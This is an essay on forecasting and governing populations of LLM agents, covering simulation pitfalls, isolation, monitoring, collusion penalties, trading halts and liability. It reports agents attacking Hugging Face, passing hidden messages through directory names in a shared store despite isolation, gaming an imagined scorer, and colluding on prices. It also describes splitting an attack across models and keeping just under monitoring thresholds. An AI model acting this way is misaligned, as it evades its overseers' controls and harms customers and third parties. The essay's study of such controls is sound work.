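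A group's behaviour can depend on its unusual members, so a simulation that matches only the average person can predict it wrongly. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people joins a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs no one else, the next needs one other, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 join. The average person needs 49.5 others. If a language model made all 100 simulated people close to this average, nobody would start the riot. LLM agents may well have this problem, since Henning and colleagues found that the agents' trading strategies varied less than people's.

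Adding realistic personas may not help if agents with different profiles still respond in similar ways. Researchers should therefore compare the whole range of responses, including rare ones, with those of real people. In Granovetter's crowd, for example, if the person who would join after one other person rioted instead needed two, the average threshold would stay almost the same, but only one person would riot.

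The wording of a prompt can also decide whether a pattern appears at all. EconAgent, a simulation of households run by GPT, reproduced the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher. The correlation was −0.62. Itkin fitted simplified households to DeepSeek's decisions and compared two descriptions of the same inflation figure:

| DeepSeek's instructions | Plain wording | More emphatic wording |
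|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Reason first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

When the model answered without reasoning first, a more emphatic description was enough to make the Phillips curve disappear. Reasoning made the results less sensitive to wording, but the values still varied between related models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) says researchers should check how robust their results are before drawing scientific conclusions. A useful check for EconAgent would be whether the Phillips curve still appears when the model and the wording are changed.

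A simulation can also get the right answer because the model's training data described the event, as may have happened with the New York epidemic and the Shanghai stock market. Removing names and dates may not be enough if the model can identify the event from other details. Publishing a forecast before an event and comparing it with what people then do would be a more convincing test. Forecasting several events would be better, because a single forecast could be right by luck.

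Different rules can produce the same pattern. EconAgent reproduced Okun's law, the tendency for output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. But the program calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. When Itkin replaced the households' work decisions with coin tosses, the correlation was even stronger, at −0.998. EconAgent's correlation therefore doesn't show whether the households behaved realistically. Researchers can test for this problem by replacing agents' decisions with random choices before they attribute a pattern to the agents' behaviour.

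The Phillips curve passed that test. Wages in the simulation respond to the balance between supply and demand for goods and not directly to employment, so the link between unemployment and inflation has to come from how the households behave. Itkin then tried three mechanisms that might produce this link. Only one, in which people worked more when prices rose, could match the published correlation. Changes in spending could have produced only a weaker one. He suggests distinguishing these two mechanisms with a second measurement, such as whether people spend a larger or smaller share of their money as unemployment rises. A simulation that matches one known pattern may therefore still predict the wrong response to a new policy, because the policy could affect work and spending differently.

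### When agents change the situation

Both calculation and simulation become much less reliable when researchers don't know in advance what agents will be able to see and do. Flint and colleagues could measure every possible memory because there were only 1,365. With ten words instead of two, there would be about ten billion. Agents that write freely to one another have far too many possible memories to list.

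Tools make collective behaviour harder to predict because agents can use them to create situations that nobody has measured. For example, an agent might write a program that changes a shared file, and other agents might then respond to the new contents. A full simulation can include these tools, but its designers have to reproduce what each one does, including any bugs that agents might exploit.

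Goals and models can also change during a run. OpenAI's researchers gave the agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem new information and switched them to a newer model partway through, so a majority force measured at the start might no longer have applied. Agents can change their own aims too. Those that attacked Hugging Face turned from their assigned tasks to studying an imaginary scorer.

A new communication channel can change which agents influence each other. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, so a simulation of the intended set-up would have contained no messages between them. A simulation that included the shared software store might have shown that they would find a way to communicate, especially as similar agents had already done so in training. But to predict how far the attack would get, OpenAI would also have needed a copy of the systems at Hugging Face, a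 separate company.

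## How can the behaviour of an agent population be controlled?

A developer who can't predict what a population of agents will do can still limit who the agents talk to, vary the models they run on, watch the group for signs of trouble, or penalise agents that harm others. Stock markets can also halt trading in an emergency, and courts can make an agent's owner pay for damage it causes. Almost all the direct evidence on LLM agents comes from laboratory experiments. The evidence on trading halts comes from real markets, but the traders were people and older programs.

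### Why safe agents aren't enough

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of groups into three kinds:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Programming agents undo one another's changes |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Three agents sabotage one another's versions of a program |
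| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people don't want them to | Two sellers' agents keep prices high |

The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to collusion, since OpenAI meant to test each agent separately.

Making an agent safe usually means making it do what its owner wants, within limits. That can't prevent conflict between owners who want different things, and agents can also fail to cooperate when it would benefit them all. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The agents could talk, yet they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

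A harmful task can also be made up of steps that look harmless. Hammond and colleagues warn that someone could break a cyberattack into such steps and give each to a different model, so that no model receives the whole plan.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that some safety guarantees are impossible even for one agent. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will do harm, we have to know whether the first program finishes, and no method can determine this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, such a method exists, but it can take impractically long.

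Franco and Gershenson also state that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might write programs but never run them, while another runs whatever it finds in a folder that starts empty but never writes anything. Neither can do damage alone, but if they share the folder, they can run any program. These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible agent, but they don't show that a particular population is dangerous or that testing it is pointless.

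A test on a single agent can reveal something about the group if it includes what the other agents might do. For example, De Marzo and colleagues' measurements of single agents predicted which groups would stay stuck on an opinion. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), single-agent safety tests can't predict collusion or cascading failures. That is probably right for a test that checks whether one agent refuses a harmful request.

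### Cutting the links

The most direct remedy is to limit which agents can message each other. If a developer splits 1,000 agents into 40 sealed groups of 25, the possible links fall from 499,500 to 12,000, and a false claim can reach at most 25 agents. This may reduce performance only slightly on some tasks, since small teams did better than one big team in Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests.

Boundaries between groups also stop useful discoveries from spreading. A small group is easier to take over, because an attacker needs fewer agents to form a committed minority, although the damage then stays inside the group.

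It can be hard to find all the links between agents. OpenAI didn't give its agents a message board, but Morris describes how they left messages in directory names in a shared software store. Anything that one agent can change and another can see may carry a message, including file names and job queues. Replacing an earlier store had stopped the messages for only about two days. A read-only store might not have stopped them either, because the agents could see which files others had requested.

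*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that many failures involve a breakdown of isolation where agents interact with users, tools or other agents. Shared memory makes recovery harder because it can retain a malicious instruction after the agent that wrote it is gone. The survey also notes that many benchmarks test only one of these boundaries at a time, while real failures cross several.

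Some of the channels that agents can use to coordinate have to stay open for a market to work. In Anthropic's market game, sellers' agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a private channel still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Hiding the listings might have stopped this, but customers need them to find the cheapest seller.

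### Mixing models

If agents fail together because they share a model, using several models should help. In the earlier example of 1,000 traders, splitting them among five completely unrelated models cuts the typical swing in the average order by more than half. If agents on different models still have a correlation of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for agents on the same model, the swing falls by only about 14%.

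Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. These were exam-style questions, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the models' trades would match.

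Mixing different models doesn't help control behaviour that they all show. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) scored collusion between two simulated firms from 0 to 4. Three pairs of different models averaged 3.2, compared with 3.0 for three pairs of identical models. With only 15 runs for each pair, the small difference means little, but mixing models clearly didn't prevent collusion.

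A mixed population can also show the faults of some of its members. In Saxena and colleagues' mixed market, two bubble-prone models set off bubbles. Mixing models probably helps most against mistakes specific to one model, such as Claude 3.5's confusion when red meant good news.

Hammond and colleagues recommend public records, called "ecosystem graphs", of which products depend on which models and data, so that people can see when different products share a model.

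### Watching the whole group

Some warning signs are visible only in the group as a whole. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests tracking how quickly agents transact, whether one group is taking over a shared resource, and whether some agents are forming a tightly connected core. The correlation between agents' decisions is another possible measure.

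The majority-force formula from the letter game suggests another possible sign. When the majority force β is below 1, the group's average opinion fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of roughly

1 / √(N(1 − β)).

For 100 agents, the size of the swings is 0.10 when β is 0 and 0.32 when β is 0.9. Growing swings could therefore show that a group is close to the point where one option takes over. But this is only a calculation, and watching for larger swings would give no warning of an attack that spreads because one agent posts a method that works.

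Venkatesh and Cui showed in the laboratory that a rule for prompting merges, based on a group-level measure, can help agents work better together. But their experiment was about wasted work, and didn't test whether the measure could warn of harm.

In the best real-world example, monitoring gave a warning in time but the response failed. OpenAI's engineers had an alert about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. We can't tell from one case how often similar alerts turn out to be harmless.

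False alarms matter because serious incidents are rare. Suppose one group of agents in 1,000 is about to cause harm, and an alarm detects 95% of harmful groups but also goes off for 1% of harmless ones. About ten of every eleven alarms will then be false, and engineers may learn to ignore all of them.

It is also hard to prove that an alarm detects a problem in the group rather than in a single agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, then examined 44 works on evaluation and benchmarks more closely. They describe isolating the effects of interaction as an open problem, because a test with many agents may only expose a weakness that a single agent has on its own.

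Companies may need to test their agents together before release, but Hammond and colleagues note that commercial secrecy could hinder this. They suggest that governments could help coordinate such tests, for example through AI safety institutes.

### Fines for firms that collude

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether published rules and penalties could stop LLM agents from colluding. In their simulated market, two firms decided each round how much to make of two products. They based it on an earlier experiment in which each product's price was

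100 − Q/2,

where Q was the total amount produced. When the firms had different costs, each could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. If firms with those costs compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, for a total profit of about 1,444. If each makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units and earns 1,800, while the price rises from about 63 to 70. Dividing the market in this way raises profits by a quarter at customers' expense.

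The researchers tried three versions of the market. One had no rules against collusion, and in another, each firm's prompt banned it. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion, such as firms specialising in different products or changing output at the same time. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Each firm's prompt explained what the program was monitoring, the firm's current status, and how it could return to good standing.

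Penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit if

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of getting caught, S is the cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, Δπ is 356, and a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs 630. That fine alone would deter the firm if the chance of paying it was at least 56% each round.

| Version | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
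|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 6% |

Each version had 90 runs, using three single models and three mixed pairs. Penalties reduced collusion in all six cases. The written ban made no reliable difference overall, and copies of GPT‑5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

This is good laboratory evidence that enforcement works better than asking, but it doesn't show how much customers would gain. The collusion score measured specialisation and market dominance, which were also among the signs that triggered fines. Two firms that shared both markets evenly while keeping output low could raise prices and still get a low score. Total profits fell by 16%, but some of that may be due to the fines themselves.

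The program also had to police the firms constantly, issuing 427 fines and taking some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The researchers had chosen the penalties after trials in the same market, and the program had only two firms to monitor. A real regulator would need reliable data from every seller and the power to collect fines from owners in other countries.

Agents can also learn from published rules how far they can go without punishment. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend secret triggers that change over time. Secret triggers would be harder to exploit, but a firm can't easily comply with a limit it doesn't know, or challenge a penalty based on one. A compromise might be to publish what is forbidden and keep the detection methods secret.

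### Separate economies for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, proposes partly separating agents' markets from the human economy. For example, agents might pay one another in a special currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If the currency's value collapsed, the controls would limit how quickly the losses spread. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, because people want agents to book real hotels and do real work.

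The separation is also hard to maintain. If most owners keep their agents inside the controlled market, an owner whose agent trades freely outside may gain an advantage. No single company can decide how separate the agent economy will be. The paper predicts that agents will join the ordinary economy unless people deliberately organise an alternative.

The paper also proposes giving every user the same budget, which their agents could spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. The aim, which comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. However, people whose agents are better at bidding might still get more for the same budget.

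*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests more detailed controls, such as a small fee for each interaction to make it expensive to flood other agents with requests. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay more, because the text would make searching harder for everyone else. Before taking on a risky task, an agent might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI judge found its actions malicious or negligent.

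Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let certified agents charge more. This would work only if customers valued the certificate and could trust the tests behind it.

The paper combines these controls with safety standards for each agent, monitoring and legal rules, so that one layer may catch what another misses. If each of four layers misses one problem in ten and their failures are unrelated, all four miss only one problem in 10,000. But if all four rely on the same AI model to recognise danger, they may miss the same problems, and the combined system could miss almost one in ten. Variety therefore matters among safeguards as well as agents.

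The controls could create new problems. If people have to approve consequential actions, agents could swamp them with requests, as Waymo's cars swamped its remote workers during the San Francisco power cut. A central registry would be valuable to anyone who wanted to control the market, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, might capture it. Both papers present proposals, not experimental results.

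### Brakes for real markets

Financial markets already have emergency controls, such as trading halts, that apply to people, older programs and LLM agents. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, if this happens before 3:25 pm. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires each exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp price move, but exchanges set their own thresholds.

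Price bands prevent trades too far from recent prices. Under the US system, Limit Up–Limit Down, most large companies' shares can't normally trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $40, trades must take place between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Order limits stop some orders before they reach the exchange. The US market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes. EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price and size of their orders and the number of messages they send. These limits would block an order if an LLM agent accidentally added three zeros to it. They are less effective against correlated behaviour, because 1,000 agents that may each sell 500 shares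 can still sell half a million together.

A kill switch cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. The EU requires one for every investment firm that uses algorithmic trading, a term broad enough to cover LLM agents that choose the timing, price or size of orders with little human involvement. US rules don't require every trading firm to have a control called a kill switch, although many exchanges offer one.

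Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading in 2012 showed why a firm needs a kill switch to stop its trading quickly. But the switch stops only that firm's agents, and it cancels their offers to buy as well as to sell. If many firms used theirs while prices were falling, the market could lose its remaining buyers.

Exchanges can also adjust more routine rules, such as the minimum price step. Hammond and colleagues cite research suggesting that a smaller step may reduce trading programs' incentive to collude.

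### Do halts calm a market?

A trading halt can give buyers time to return, but it can also make investors rush to sell beforehand for fear of being unable to sell during it. In the 2010 flash crash, the futures market began to recover after a five-second pause. This is consistent with the pause giving buyers time to return, though prices might have recovered anyway.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 7% falls in the index halted all US share trading on four days. The index never reached the 13% threshold, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of the exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rule, and nobody can rerun those days without the halts to compare.

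China had a much worse experience with trading halts. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under a new rule, a 5% fall triggered a 15-minute halt. Investors sold heavily when trading resumed, and within minutes the fall had reached 7%, which closed the market for the day. The same thing happened three days later, and the regulator suspended the rule. Because the two thresholds were so close together, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

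*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how prices can become more volatile as they approach a trading halt, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The paper also reports supporting evidence from real markets.

Many small pauses can cause confusion too. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders normally value a fund from the prices of the shares it owns, which is hard while some of those shares aren't trading.

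The evidence supports brief trading halts with well-separated thresholds more strongly than halts in general, but none of it involves LLM agents. Agents that share a model might all decide to sell at the same moment before a halt, which would strengthen the magnet effect. A 15-minute halt gives people time to think, but thousands of agents could spend it reading the same alarming commentary and behave even more alike when trading resumes.

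### Who pays for the harm?

Suppose 1,000 people each tell an agent to protect their savings. The agents all sell because of the same false story, and a pension fund loses money in the resulting crash. Hammond and colleagues identify two obstacles to holding anyone liable. First, liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and courts have rarely had to decide what users and developers should expect of an agent. Second, even if every agent has a responsible owner, a court still has to divide responsibility among the owners.

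There has been some progress on the first obstacle. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers and users from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

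For the second obstacle, Hammond and colleagues point to joint and several liability, an established legal rule. If three companies are responsible for a loss of €9 million, the victim can recover the whole amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. The rule helps if one company is bankrupt or abroad. It doesn't help the pension fund if a court finds that each of the 1,000 owners acted reasonably, or that each sale was too small to matter.

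Tomašev and colleagues compare a group of agents to a company, which the law can hold responsible as a single body. The comparison works well for a swarm with one owner, but agents with different owners have no shared funds to pay damages. Compulsory insurance could provide the money. A registered identity for every agent, linked to its legal owner, would show who placed each order, though not which orders caused a crash.

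Competition law also has a gap, because price-fixing bans in the US and the EU generally apply only when firms agree or otherwise coordinate, and sellers' agents may keep prices high just by watching each other. Another California law, in effect since January 2026, covers pricing programs shared by competitors, but only where there is a conspiracy or coercion. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, pricing agents kept prices high without either.

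### Rules written for one system at a time

The EU's AI Act mainly places duties on the companies that develop or use a particular AI system or model. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and managing road traffic safety, but not trading shares. Even for listed uses, each provider manages the risks of its own system, and no one has a general duty to assess a population of agents from different companies.

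The Act comes closest to covering groups of agents in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, includes collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies to consider. But each developer starts its assessment from its own model, and may know little about the agents that model will interact with.

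The EU's new product liability rules deal more directly with connected products. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt them. The rules treat software as a product and require courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with a product. Several companies can each be liable for the full damage. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, and exclude purely financial losses, so they could help someone hurt when two delivery robots collide but not an investor who loses money in a market crash.

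Regulators' recent proposals on agents also mostly address individual organisations. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance. Singapore's voluntary January 2026 framework for agentic AI recommends that organisations limit what their agents can do and keep people accountable for them. The system-wide exercises Adrian proposes would come closer to testing a whole population.
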